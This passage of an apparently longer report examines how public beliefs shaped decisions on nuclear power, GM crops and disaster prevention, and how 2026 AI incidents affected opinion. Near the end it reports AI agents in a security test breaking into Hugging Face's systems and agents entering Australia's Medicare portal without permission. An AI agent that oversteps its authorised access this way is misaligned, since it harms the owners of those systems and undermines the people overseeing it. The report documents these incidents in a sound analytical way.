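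Slovic is more sympathetic to the public. With Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he argued that fear of nuclear power isn't irrational, partly because people know experts disagree and have made serious mistakes, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils. Experts can also be overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. The committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated its margin of error, but couldn't tell by how much.

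John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued that a reactor is so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis is far larger than the tiny probability of disaster the analysis produces. Suppose, for example, that engineers calculate a 1 in 2 million chance of a disaster this year, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 95,000, roughly twenty times what they calculated. A layman who distrusts the engineers may therefore be closer to the truth than someone who accepts their number.

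The opponents of nuclear power were right to expect a serious accident within their lifetimes, as Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed. But they greatly overestimated the deaths, and here the accidents supported the experts. United Nations agencies projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed at Chernobyl. Other estimates are much higher, but most of them are in the tens of thousands.

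So the public was partly mistaken and partly using a different standard. How often reactors melt down and how many people die when they do are factual questions, but whether it is worse for 1,000 people to die together than one at a time is a question of value. An expert who treats the two as equally bad is also making a value judgment, and training in risk assessment gives him no special authority to make it.

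Better information may not have closed the gap. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by explaining why each possible leak is improbable, and leaves them thinking that they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. *The perception gap*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, is more hopeful and recommends comparing nuclear power with other risks. But it also attributes acceptance to trust in the people who manage a technology and to seeing some personal benefit from it, neither of which a lecture on radiation provides.

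The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people tend to believe claims about danger that suit their group's view of how society should work, a tendency he calls *cultural cognition*. Americans who favour equality and collective action tend to see nuclear power as dangerous, while those who favour hierarchy and individual enterprise tend to see it as safe. In a survey of about 1,500 American adults that Kahan, Slovic and others published in 2012, people with better scientific knowledge and numeracy worried less about nuclear power, but the difference between the two camps was larger among them. Education might therefore reduce fear while increasing disagreement. If the camps err in opposite directions, some of their mistakes will cancel out in a national vote, but the result may depend mostly on which camp is larger.

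People's views on AI resemble those on nuclear power in some ways. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI regulations. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety ahead of innovation, and this preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky and unpredictable. The two political scientists compare these results with attitudes to nuclear energy. The survey doesn't show that seeing AI as risky caused the preference, since someone who already dislikes AI may both call it risky and want it restricted.

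Left–right ideology, however, had no effect on which regulations people chose, so as of December 2025 AI had not divided them as nuclear power divides Kahan's two camps. People who knew more about AI supported regulating it more, which does not fit the expectation that knowledge will calm the public.

### Austria, Sweden and Germany decide

Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when voters decided in November 1978 whether to switch it on. About 50.5% voted no, a majority of roughly 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 of them had voted yes instead, so false beliefs about accidents could easily have decided the result, but so could party politics. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his political opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed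 in office, and parliament banned nuclear power within weeks.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot eventually ended nuclear power. Two of them, which together received 58% of the vote, let the country finish and use twelve reactors, then close them when its need for electricity allowed. The third, which required closure within ten years, received 39%. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010, which had not been on the ballot. The result is a poor measure of what Swedes believed, because voters who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently could not vote for it, however well they understood radiation.

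Germany set its nuclear policy without a referendum. A centre-left government passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the life of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. According to The Moscow Times (2010), she promised efficient and environmentally friendly energy, while the opposition accused her of "selling safety for money". Five months later a tsunami struck Fukushima, and within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. In June 2011 parliament voted by a huge majority to close the rest by the end of 2022.

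German reactors were no more dangerous in June than in February. The accident gave some evidence that a rich country with skilled engineers could suffer a meltdown, but Merkel's reversal looks large for one new piece of evidence, and her party faced an important election in Baden-Württemberg about two weeks after the tsunami. It won the most votes but lost power to a coalition led by the Greens. Merkel had also asked for advice from a commission of reactor specialists, which found the German plants fairly robust, and an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. This resembles Christiano's division between citizens who choose the aims and experts who find the means, except that Merkel, not the citizens, chose who would speak about aims.

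Public opinion then changed faster than the policy. *Out of phase* (Deschênes, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices rose sharply, the government kept the last three reactors running a few months past the deadline. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% thought closing them was wrong, but the reactors closed that month.

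### What Germany's exit cost

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the closures by comparing Germany as it was with a Germany whose reactors kept running after 2011. For the comparison, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid.

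"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. It estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

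An earlier version of the study estimated that the phaseout caused 1,100 additional deaths a year and cost $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for air pollution, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Dividing the $8.7 billion by the 1,100 deaths gives about $7.9 million per death. Someone who accepted the same death toll but valued a life at half as much would arrive at a much lower cost.

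The number of deaths is uncertain too. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths over twelve years (about 480 a year) and 230 million tonnes of carbon emissions. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000 deaths over fifteen years (about 1,600 a year) and 950 million tonnes. In all three estimates the closures caused deaths, but the highest annual toll is more than three times the lowest.

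The main weakness of such estimates is that they depend on assumptions about what Germany would have done without Merkel's decision. The 2002 law would have closed several of the oldest reactors within a few years anyway, so some of these deaths may be due to that law and not to her decision. Supporters of the exit can also argue that Germany wouldn't have built so much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. The study allows for some faster investment after 2011, but a model of hourly electricity production can't show what German politicians would have done.

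A voter who dreaded nuclear accidents ten times as much as other ways of dying would still have had a strong reason to keep open the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011. In about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) of operation worldwide, no other accident has been as deadly as Chernobyl. If Chernobyl eventually kills 4,000 people, and the eight reactors were as dangerous as the world average, they would have caused an average of 1.6 deaths a year. To outweigh 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, each nuclear death would have to count for almost 700 ordinary ones, or about 46 if Chernobyl's true toll is 60,000, as some critics estimate. These figures leave out the cost of evacuating cities and storing waste, which would lower them. Most of the case for closing the reactors therefore has to rest on those costs or on a mistake about the facts.

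Deschênes suggests that the phase-out stayed popular because Germans could easily picture a nuclear accident, and some remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. Voters also can't see any accident the closures prevented. Anderson's process of trying a policy and correcting it depends on voters noticing its effects, but they couldn't see the main harms or benefits of the phase-out.

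### How long it took to change course

Several countries have since reversed their decisions against nuclear power, or tried to.

| Country | Decision against nuclear power | Later change | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | None | 48 so far |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors, 2010 | 30 |
| Belgium | Phase-out law, 2003 | Parliament repealed the phase-out, 2025 | 22 |
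| Germany | Phase-out law, 2011 | None | 15 so far |
| Switzerland | Referendum banning new plants, 2017 | Government asked parliament to lift the ban, 2025 | 8, to the proposal |
| Taiwan | Law ending nuclear power by 2025, passed in 2017 | Referendum removed the deadline, 2018 | Under 2 |

These intervals measure how long it took to change a policy, which isn't always the same as correcting a mistake. Climate change gave countries a better reason to want nuclear power than they had in 1980, and the war in Ukraine made relying on imported gas look dangerous. Deschênes notes that South Korea paused its phase-out over worries about energy security. A voter in 1980 couldn't have foreseen the war, so some of these countries may have decided sensibly both times.

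Changing the law also doesn't restore the lost electricity supply. Sweden had closed only two of its twelve reactors by 2010, so it still had most of them when it reversed its policy. It removed its remaining limit of ten reactors in 2024, but hasn't yet finished a new one. Germany has been dismantling its plants, and a new government that wanted nuclear power back would have to spend many years building replacements. A country that paused AI development might be able to restart much sooner, because it would still have its researchers and data centres unless they had moved abroad.

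Taiwan changed its law fastest, but its reactors closed anyway. Although voters removed the 2025 closure deadline in 2018, the government didn't renew the licences, and the last reactor shut down in May 2025. Three months later, Taiwan held a referendum on whether to restart the plant if it passed safety checks. About 74% of those who voted, or 4.3 million people, said yes. But the law required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million, so the proposal failed. Under this rule, staying at home had the same effect on the outcome as voting no, whether people were opposed, badly informed or just busy.

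## Genetically modified crops in Europe: measured ignorance and a lasting restriction

In the 1990s, European governments had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops, plants into which scientists have inserted genes, often from another species. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tracked public opinion with a regular survey, the Eurobarometer. Interviewers also tested people's knowledge with true-or-false statements, including "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do."

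The statement is false, because all tomatoes contain genes. In the 15 countries that then made up the EU, 35% of people got it right in 1996, 35% in 1999, 36% in 2002 and 41% in 2005. In 1999, 35% gave the wrong answer and 30% didn't know. Supporters of GM crops often said that 70% of Europeans believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes, but *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that this figure included everyone who had said "don't know".

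Those who did answer in 1999 split evenly between right and wrong, as they would have if they had all guessed. Some may have formed an opinion only when asked. But the survey's designers based the statement on things people had said in discussion groups. Two other statements came from the same source: that GM animals are always bigger, and that eating GM fruit could change a person's genes. In 2005, about 25% to 35% of Europeans agreed with each of the three.

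### A moratorium without a law

After October 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops, though no law required it to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. They held 30 of the national governments' 87 votes in the Council, enough to deny any crop the required majority. The Commission could have approved crops anyway but chose not to. This *de facto* moratorium lasted until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

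By then the EU had adopted stricter rules. A 2001 directive required companies to assess a crop's risks to health and the environment and to monitor it after approval. Since April 2004, food has needed a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient comes from a GM crop. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half did.

The restriction has lasted much longer than the moratorium. In 2009 six EU countries grew about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, less than 0.1% of the 134 million hectares grown worldwide. The only GM crop that European farmers still grow is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. But the EU imports a great deal of GM soya to feed its livestock, and meat and milk from those animals need no GM label.

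### Opponents who overrate their knowledge

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it, and averaged the two ratings. Participants also rated how well they understood GM food. They then judged whether 15 scientific statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", were true. They gained up to three points for a right answer and lost up to three for a wrong one, depending on how confident they were.

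Each extra point of opposition was associated with a test score 1.35 points lower and a self-rating about a quarter of a point higher. On average, someone at 7 on the opposition scale scored about eight points lower than someone at 1, on a test with a 90-point range, but rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher. Among the most extreme opponents, people with lower scores tended to rate their understanding higher. Results were similar when the researchers counted only the five statements about genetics.

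The evidence from Europe is weaker. The researchers gave the Eurobarometer quiz to 500 people in France and 519 in Germany, and measured their opposition by asking what they would buy, what they wanted regulated and whether they would protest. Stronger opponents again claimed to know more, but their lower scores could have been due to chance. The researchers then reanalysed the 2005 Eurobarometer and found that opposition and knowledge had a correlation of −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany. The correlation was negative and statistically significant in 20 of 25 countries. They concluded that their own European surveys had probably missed a real effect. That seems right, but the effect is small, since squaring the French and German correlations shows that differences in quiz knowledge account for only about 3% of the variation in opposition.

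Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others reported in 2022 that people who reject the scientific consensus on several other subjects, including vaccines and nuclear power, also tend to know less and think they know more. The pattern was weaker on politically divisive subjects such as climate change, where Fernbach's earlier study had found no significant effect. In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 British adults, Cristina Fonseca and colleagues found that both strong supporters and strong opponents of genetic science were confident that they understood it. In Fernbach's American data, too, the people least opposed to GM food rated their understanding slightly higher than people who were slightly more opposed. The strong supporters in the British survey had better grounds for their confidence, since they did well on the test.

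Overconfidence matters to a democracy because people who think they already understand a subject have less reason to learn more about it. It would also make opponents harder to persuade than their test scores suggest. But these surveys measured people only once, so they can't show whether overconfidence led people to oppose GM food or whether people became overconfident after they came to oppose it.

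### Testing the deficit model

In 2003 the European Commission blamed citizens' "unjustified fears and prejudice" for driving biotechnology companies out of the EU, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. Complaints like this often assume a *deficit model*, the claim that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and would support it if they learned the facts.

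If the model is right, people who know more should be more favourable. Nick Allum and colleagues tested this in 2008 by combining nearly 200 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more science had slightly more positive attitudes to it, but the average correlation was below 0.1, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitude. The strength of the link varied between technologies. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, 29% of people who followed biotechnology closely and knew most about it opposed GM food, compared with 43% of those who had barely heard of biotechnology. That is a bigger gap, but people who follow biotechnology may have liked it to begin with.

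Changes over time don't fit the model well. Between 1996 and 2005, Europeans' answers to most of the genetics questions improved, while support for GM food fell in most countries. Among people with an opinion, it fell from 59% to 27% in the Netherlands and from 47% to 22% in Germany. Better knowledge wasn't enough to keep support from falling, though it might have raised support by a few points while something else lowered it by much more.

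The best evidence for the model comes from teaching people and measuring the effect. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues reported in 2019 that students who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food came to see it as less risky and became more willing to eat it. So lessons can change minds, at least among students who complete a course. But a government can't easily give a whole electorate five weeks of lessons, and most voters would have little reason to attend.

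### Judging the institutions

The sociologist Brian Wynne, who led the research by Marris and colleagues, argues that the deficit model is wrong about the public's reasons. His team held 55 discussion groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 1999. The participants readily admitted that they knew little about genetics. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would pay if something went wrong. Knowing that every tomato has genes would not have answered these questions.

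The facts participants used were mostly about how institutions had behaved. Their main example was BSE, or "mad cow disease". British ministers had insisted it was no danger to people, then admitted in 1996 that it probably was. Participants thought regulators normally behaved this way, and expected the same with GM crops. They also knew that bees fly from field to field and that people don't always follow safety rules. They didn't demand a guarantee of no risk, but they distrusted officials who denied being uncertain.

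This seems to conflict with Fernbach's finding because the two studies describe different people. Most of Wynne's participants were ambivalent, whereas Fernbach found that extreme opponents overestimated their knowledge the most. The discussion groups are good evidence of what ordinary people wanted to know, but weaker evidence of what caused opposition, since people may give respectable reasons for a view they hold for other reasons.

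Support for GM food fell in the Netherlands and France even as trust in the biotechnology industry rose, which suggests that distrust wasn't the main cause of opposition. The Eurobarometer asked whether the industry was doing a good job for society. In the Netherlands, the share who thought so minus the share who didn't rose from 35 percentage points in 2002 to 62 in 2005, while support for GM food fell from 52% to 27%. In France, the same measure rose from -35 points in 1999 to 37 in 2005, while support fell from 28% to 23%. The survey's researchers suggest that people had started to associate the industry with medicine rather than food, which may explain part of this. Even so, general trust in companies doesn't predict support for GM food much better than knowledge of tomatoes does.

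### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially, in a six-week debate called "GM Nation?" In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005), the debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, describe two very different ways of taking part.

Anyone could attend the open meetings. There were six large national ones, about 40 run mostly by councils and other big organisations, and more than 600 local ones, often organised by voluntary groups. About 20,000 people came. Organisers also handed out a questionnaire and posted it online, and more than 36,500 people filled it in.

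The organisers also recruited 77 people to ten closed groups as a check on the open meetings. They chose people from a broad mix of backgrounds. According to the Open University's teaching material on the debate, they excluded those who already knew a lot about GM crops or had been involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject on their own, using official material and anything else they could find, and kept diaries.

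In the questionnaires, 54% of respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food, according to extracts from the official report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). GMWatch campaigns against GM crops, but its page also includes criticism from CropGen, a group funded by the biotechnology industry. CropGen objected that openly anti-GM organisations had organised and chaired many of the meetings.

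After the debate ended, the evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people chosen to match the British population. Ipsos' *GM Food* and GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* report the results. The survey's wording differed from the questionnaire's, so the comparison is only approximate.

| | "GM Nation?" questionnaires | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
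| Opposition | 54% never want GM crops grown in Britain | 36% oppose GM |
| Too little known about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| Possible benefits for developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| Possible benefits for consumers | 14% (cheaper food) | 45% |
| Possible benefits for the environment | 14% (fewer chemicals) | 44% |

In the survey, only 13% supported GM and 39% were undecided. The public was therefore worried about GM crops, but much less firmly opposed to them than the questionnaires suggested.

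*Self-selection*, in which people decide whether to take part, can easily produce a gap like this. If 36% of the public opposes GM and opponents are about twice as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire, 54% of the returned questionnaires will come from opponents. The result on developing countries would require people who saw no benefit there to be more than eight times as likely to reply as people who saw one. Collecting more questionnaires doesn't correct this bias. A random sample of 36,500 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but these people chose to take part, and their result on developing countries was 43 points away from the survey's.

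The organisers did look for signs of bias. The 22% of respondents who had not been to a meeting, read a booklet or visited the website, and so had presumably got the form from someone else, held views no different from the rest. This is a weak test, because people tend to pass forms to friends who think as they do. The organisers also read 200 of the written comments and found only three that repeated the same prepared text, which suggests there was no organised campaign. But thousands of people who each reply out of anger can bias a result just as much.

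FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says the evaluators concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling. A committee of MPs was more critical in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), complaining that the debate had mostly reached people who already held views on GM, and that the scientific and economic reviews meant to inform it had come out too late. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and time.

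The 77 recruited participants are a better test of the deficit model than the questionnaires, because they started out knowing little. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks, though they were also more willing than committed opponents to accept some long-term benefits, according to the BBC report on GMWatch's page. McPhetres's students became less worried as they learned. This may be because the students studied how genetic modification works, while the British participants read whatever they liked during a summer of hostile news coverage. The British group was also small, and there was no comparison group that met twice without studying the subject.

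Public opinion didn't settle the matter. Trials on British farms had found that the weedkillers used with GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than conventional farming did, while those used with GM maize left more. In March 2004 the government said it would oppose the beet and rape but allow the maize under conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic.

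### Gene editing and the law in 2026

Newer techniques, called *gene editing*, let scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the 2001 directive. In 2023 the Commission proposed looser rules, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a version of them. The agreed version treats a gene-edited plant much like an ordinary one if it has no more than 20 changes, all of kinds that conventional breeding could also have produced. Herbicide-tolerant plants don't qualify. Seeds of qualifying plants need a label, but food made from those plants doesn't.

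Both institutions still had to formally adopt the agreement, and the new rules apply only two years after they enter into force. Gene-edited crops therefore remain GM crops under EU law throughout 2026.

Little evidence suggests that the public had learned much about gene editing before negotiators agreed to loosen the rules. In a 2019 survey for the European Food Safety Authority, only about one in five people had heard of it. But Europeans had for years been more relaxed about some kinds of genetic change than others. In 2010, Eurobarometer interviewers described two ways of making apples resistant to disease, both of which would reduce the need for pesticides. Only 33% of people wanted to encourage adding a gene from a bacterium or an animal, while 55% wanted to encourage adding one from a wild apple. The new rules partly follow that distinction, which people could make without knowing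 much genetics.

England has already loosened its rules, with an Act passed in 2023. In a public consultation two years earlier, most individuals who replied wanted to keep regulating gene-edited plants as GM. The government went ahead anyway, which was easier to defend because those respondents were also self-selected.

### How much false beliefs can explain

Ignorance of genetics explains very little of the restriction. Suppose that knowledge does cause support, and that Europe had raised everyone's score on the ten-question quiz in 2005 by enough to bring the average up to a level that only one person in six actually reached. Given the correlations Fernbach found, support for GM food would have risen from 23% to about 28% in France and from 22% to about 28% in Germany. Such a short quiz measures knowledge imprecisely, so the true correlations may be stronger. Even if they were twice as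 strong, support would have reached only about a third in each country.

Beliefs about safety matter much more. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, whether people thought GM food was safe predicted their support better than whether they thought it useful, fair or natural. In one of Fernbach's American surveys, 73% of those with any objection gave food safety or health as their main reason. Fernbach also cites a Pew poll in which 88% of scientists thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public. The belief that the GM food now on sale is poisonous is almost certainly wrong. But the 85% of Britons who said that scientists don't know enough about its long-term effects were partly judging how much evidence is enough, so some of the disagreement, as with nuclear power, is about how cautious to be.

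False beliefs about safety don't lead to a restriction by themselves. Americans share them, and over 90% of Fernbach's first sample reported at least some opposition to GM food. Yet GM varieties make up more than 90% of the maize and soya planted in the United States. American agencies approved these crops in the 1990s, before most people had an opinion about them, and didn't need a vote by state governments. In the EU, governments whose voters disliked GM food could block it. In 1999, among people with an opinion, only 21% of Greeks, 28% of the French and 29% of Luxembourgers supported GM food, compared with 58% of Spaniards, whose farmers were already growing GM maize.

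Those five governments would probably have had much less reason to block approvals in 1999 if the belief that GM food was dangerous had not been widespread. But that belief can't explain why the restriction lasted longer in some places than in others. In 2010 support for GM food was 44% in Britain and 35% in Spain, yet Spain was growing GM crops and Britain was not. By then seed companies and supermarkets had made their own decisions, and a British shopper who changed her mind about GM food would have found almost none to buy.

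## Whether voters reward prevention: disaster spending and the AI incidents of 2026

European governments that blocked GM crops were trying to prevent a harm that most scientists didn't expect, and many of their voters approved. Officials who want to prevent a more likely harm may find it harder to win approval. If a town's flood wall works, voters pay for it and then see nothing happen. A politician who wants to regulate AI before it causes a disaster has the same problem. The best-known evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from American spending on natural disasters.

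### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how more than 3,000 American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and how much the federal government spent on disasters there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

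Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because a county on the Florida coast differs from one in Vermont in many ways besides disaster spending. The researchers' statistical model therefore gave each county its own baseline and removed nationwide swings in each election, such as those caused by a recession. It also adjusted for disaster damage and for the previous vote in the county for the president's party. This let them test whether that party did better than usual in a county after spending more than usual there.

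Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error allows a gain of at most about 0.1 percentage points from the same increase.

The design's main weakness is that governments don't hand out relief at random. A county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point the president's party had won there in the previous election. The model adjusts for past support, but if a White House sends money to places where it already expects to gain votes, the estimated effect of relief would include votes the party would have won anyway. The preparedness result is less vulnerable to this problem because past support didn't predict where that money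 went.

It is also unclear whether voters were ignoring prevention or ignoring public works. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded prevention money paid directly to them. Short memories don't seem to be the cause, although Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, since relief over three years won about as many votes as relief in the final year.

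### What a dollar of preparedness saved

To estimate the cost of this neglect, Healy and Malhotra used a similar model to predict disaster damage based on preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more on preparedness reduced later damage by about 0.105%. That saved about $49.4 million of the average $47 billion in damage per cycle. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, so each extra dollar spent saved about $7.37 in a single cycle.

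A flood wall lasts longer than that, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. The researchers assumed that preparedness loses 6% of its value a year and used an interest rate of 4%. Each four-year term's saving is then worth about two thirds of the one before, so the savings are roughly $5.00, $3.40, $2.30 and so on, which add up to about $15.

The $15 figure is very uncertain. The margin of error in the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The calculation also assumes that preparedness works as well in the places that suffer the worst disasters as it does elsewhere. And $15 is an average over past projects, so if officials chose the most urgent ones first, the next one would probably save less. Even at $3, preparedness would have been a good investment, but voters did not reward it.

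### Attentive voters, rational voters

Gasper and Reeves judge voters more favorably in *Make It Rain?*. They studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006, using the unusually clear division of responsibility for disaster declarations in American law. A governor asks for a federal declaration, which opens the way to aid, and the president alone decides whether to grant it. When the president agreed, his party gained about half a point in the county and the governor gained about four. When the president refused, his party lost almost a point across the state, while the governor gained 2.7 points even though no aid had arrived.

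Voters also punished both officials for the bad weather itself, but a declaration usually more than made up for it. The four-point gain may not hold everywhere, since the paper's supplementary results show that declarations reduced governors' votes in races held in presidential election years. Still, voters were fairly sophisticated in punishing the official who refused help.

But an electorate can judge responses to disasters well and still ignore prevention. Gasper and Reeves accept that politicians may have an incentive to spend too little on reducing damage, because they can win back the votes they lose after a storm by declaring a disaster. An official who neglects the levees and then rushes to help might even gain votes overall.

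*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) shows that punishing politicians after a hurricane can also be rational. Suppose 70% of incumbents are competent, compared with 50% of challengers, and only a hurricane reveals which incumbents prepared properly. Voters sensibly re-elect every incumbent if there is no hurricane, but after one they can identify the incompetent 30% and vote them out. Hurricanes then reduce the re-election rate from 100% to 70%, even though voters don't blame politicians for the hurricane itself.

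A swing against the party in power after a disaster isn't enough to show that voters are irrational. In Ashworth and colleagues' model, a disaster changes the re-election rate even when voters are rational, except in special cases, chiefly when it makes the results of government no more or less revealing about the incumbent's quality. If incumbents were usually worse than their challengers, a hurricane could raise their re-election rate, because the good ones would get a chance to show they were good.

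This doesn't fully answer Healy and Malhotra, because voters in the hurricane example do reward preparation once a storm has tested it. But in the county data, preparedness money from the previous cycle won no detectable votes even where disaster then struck, though by then a different party was sometimes in office.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer a more direct defence. In their model, politicians' motives are hidden, and fully rational voters re-elect most incumbents even though they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. Hidden motives could matter because a voter who can't tell a useful levee from a favour to a construction company has reason to distrust anyone who proposes either. But even if voters are rational, spending too little on prevention still leaves towns more exposed to floods.

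Surveys suggest that people want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) found that a majority supported it even after hearing counterarguments, and even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also favoured candidates who pursued prevention, and the paper cites election results suggesting that people vote accordingly. A possible reason these findings differ from the county data is that survey respondents are told about prevention, whereas few voters in a presidential election know what the federal government has spent on their local flood defences.

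California's Proposition 1E fits this explanation. In 2006, 64% of voters approved the measure, which authorized $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County 67% approved it, although most of the money would be spent elsewhere. But experts had been calling the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" since January 2005, and California took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument.

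### When the first disaster is the only lesson

Retrospective voting has a great advantage for badly informed people because they can judge a party by whether floods happen, without understanding levees. Suppose a party is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the chance of a serious flood during a term is 20% under a careful party and 40% under a careless one. After one term without a serious flood, voters should think there is a 57% chance that the party is careful. After five such terms in a row, they should think it is 81%. If a serious flood comes, they can vote the party out and rebuild.

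Now suppose the danger is an AI catastrophe, with a chance of 1% per term under a careful party and 2% under a careless one. After five terms without a catastrophe, the chance that the party is careful has risen only from 50% to 51%. Voters would have learned almost nothing in 20 years about whether the party was careful, even though a careless party is twice as dangerous. If the catastrophe is irreversible, the first event from which voters could learn much would also come too late for them to correct their mistake.

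Many harms from AI, such as scams, lost jobs and higher power bills, are like floods in that voters can notice them, blame someone and demand a change. In the worst cases, such as an AI system that humans can no longer control, relief might be impossible, so an electorate that rewards only relief gives officials very little reason to prevent such cases.

In Ashworth and colleagues' terms, a smaller failure, such as a near miss, might show voters how well someone had prepared without destroying anything they couldn't replace. Healy and Malhotra give the encouraging example of airport security, a form of prevention that every passenger can see. The American government invested heavily in it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

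### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In another 2026 incident, agents accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Neither incident was a catastrophe, so they can be used to test whether warnings are enough to change public opinion.

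By then, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had interviewed Americans about AI twice, and 1,241 people had taken part both times. The table gives the results from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
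| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Most of the increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%. The small changes in views on regulation and AI's expected impact could be due to chance.

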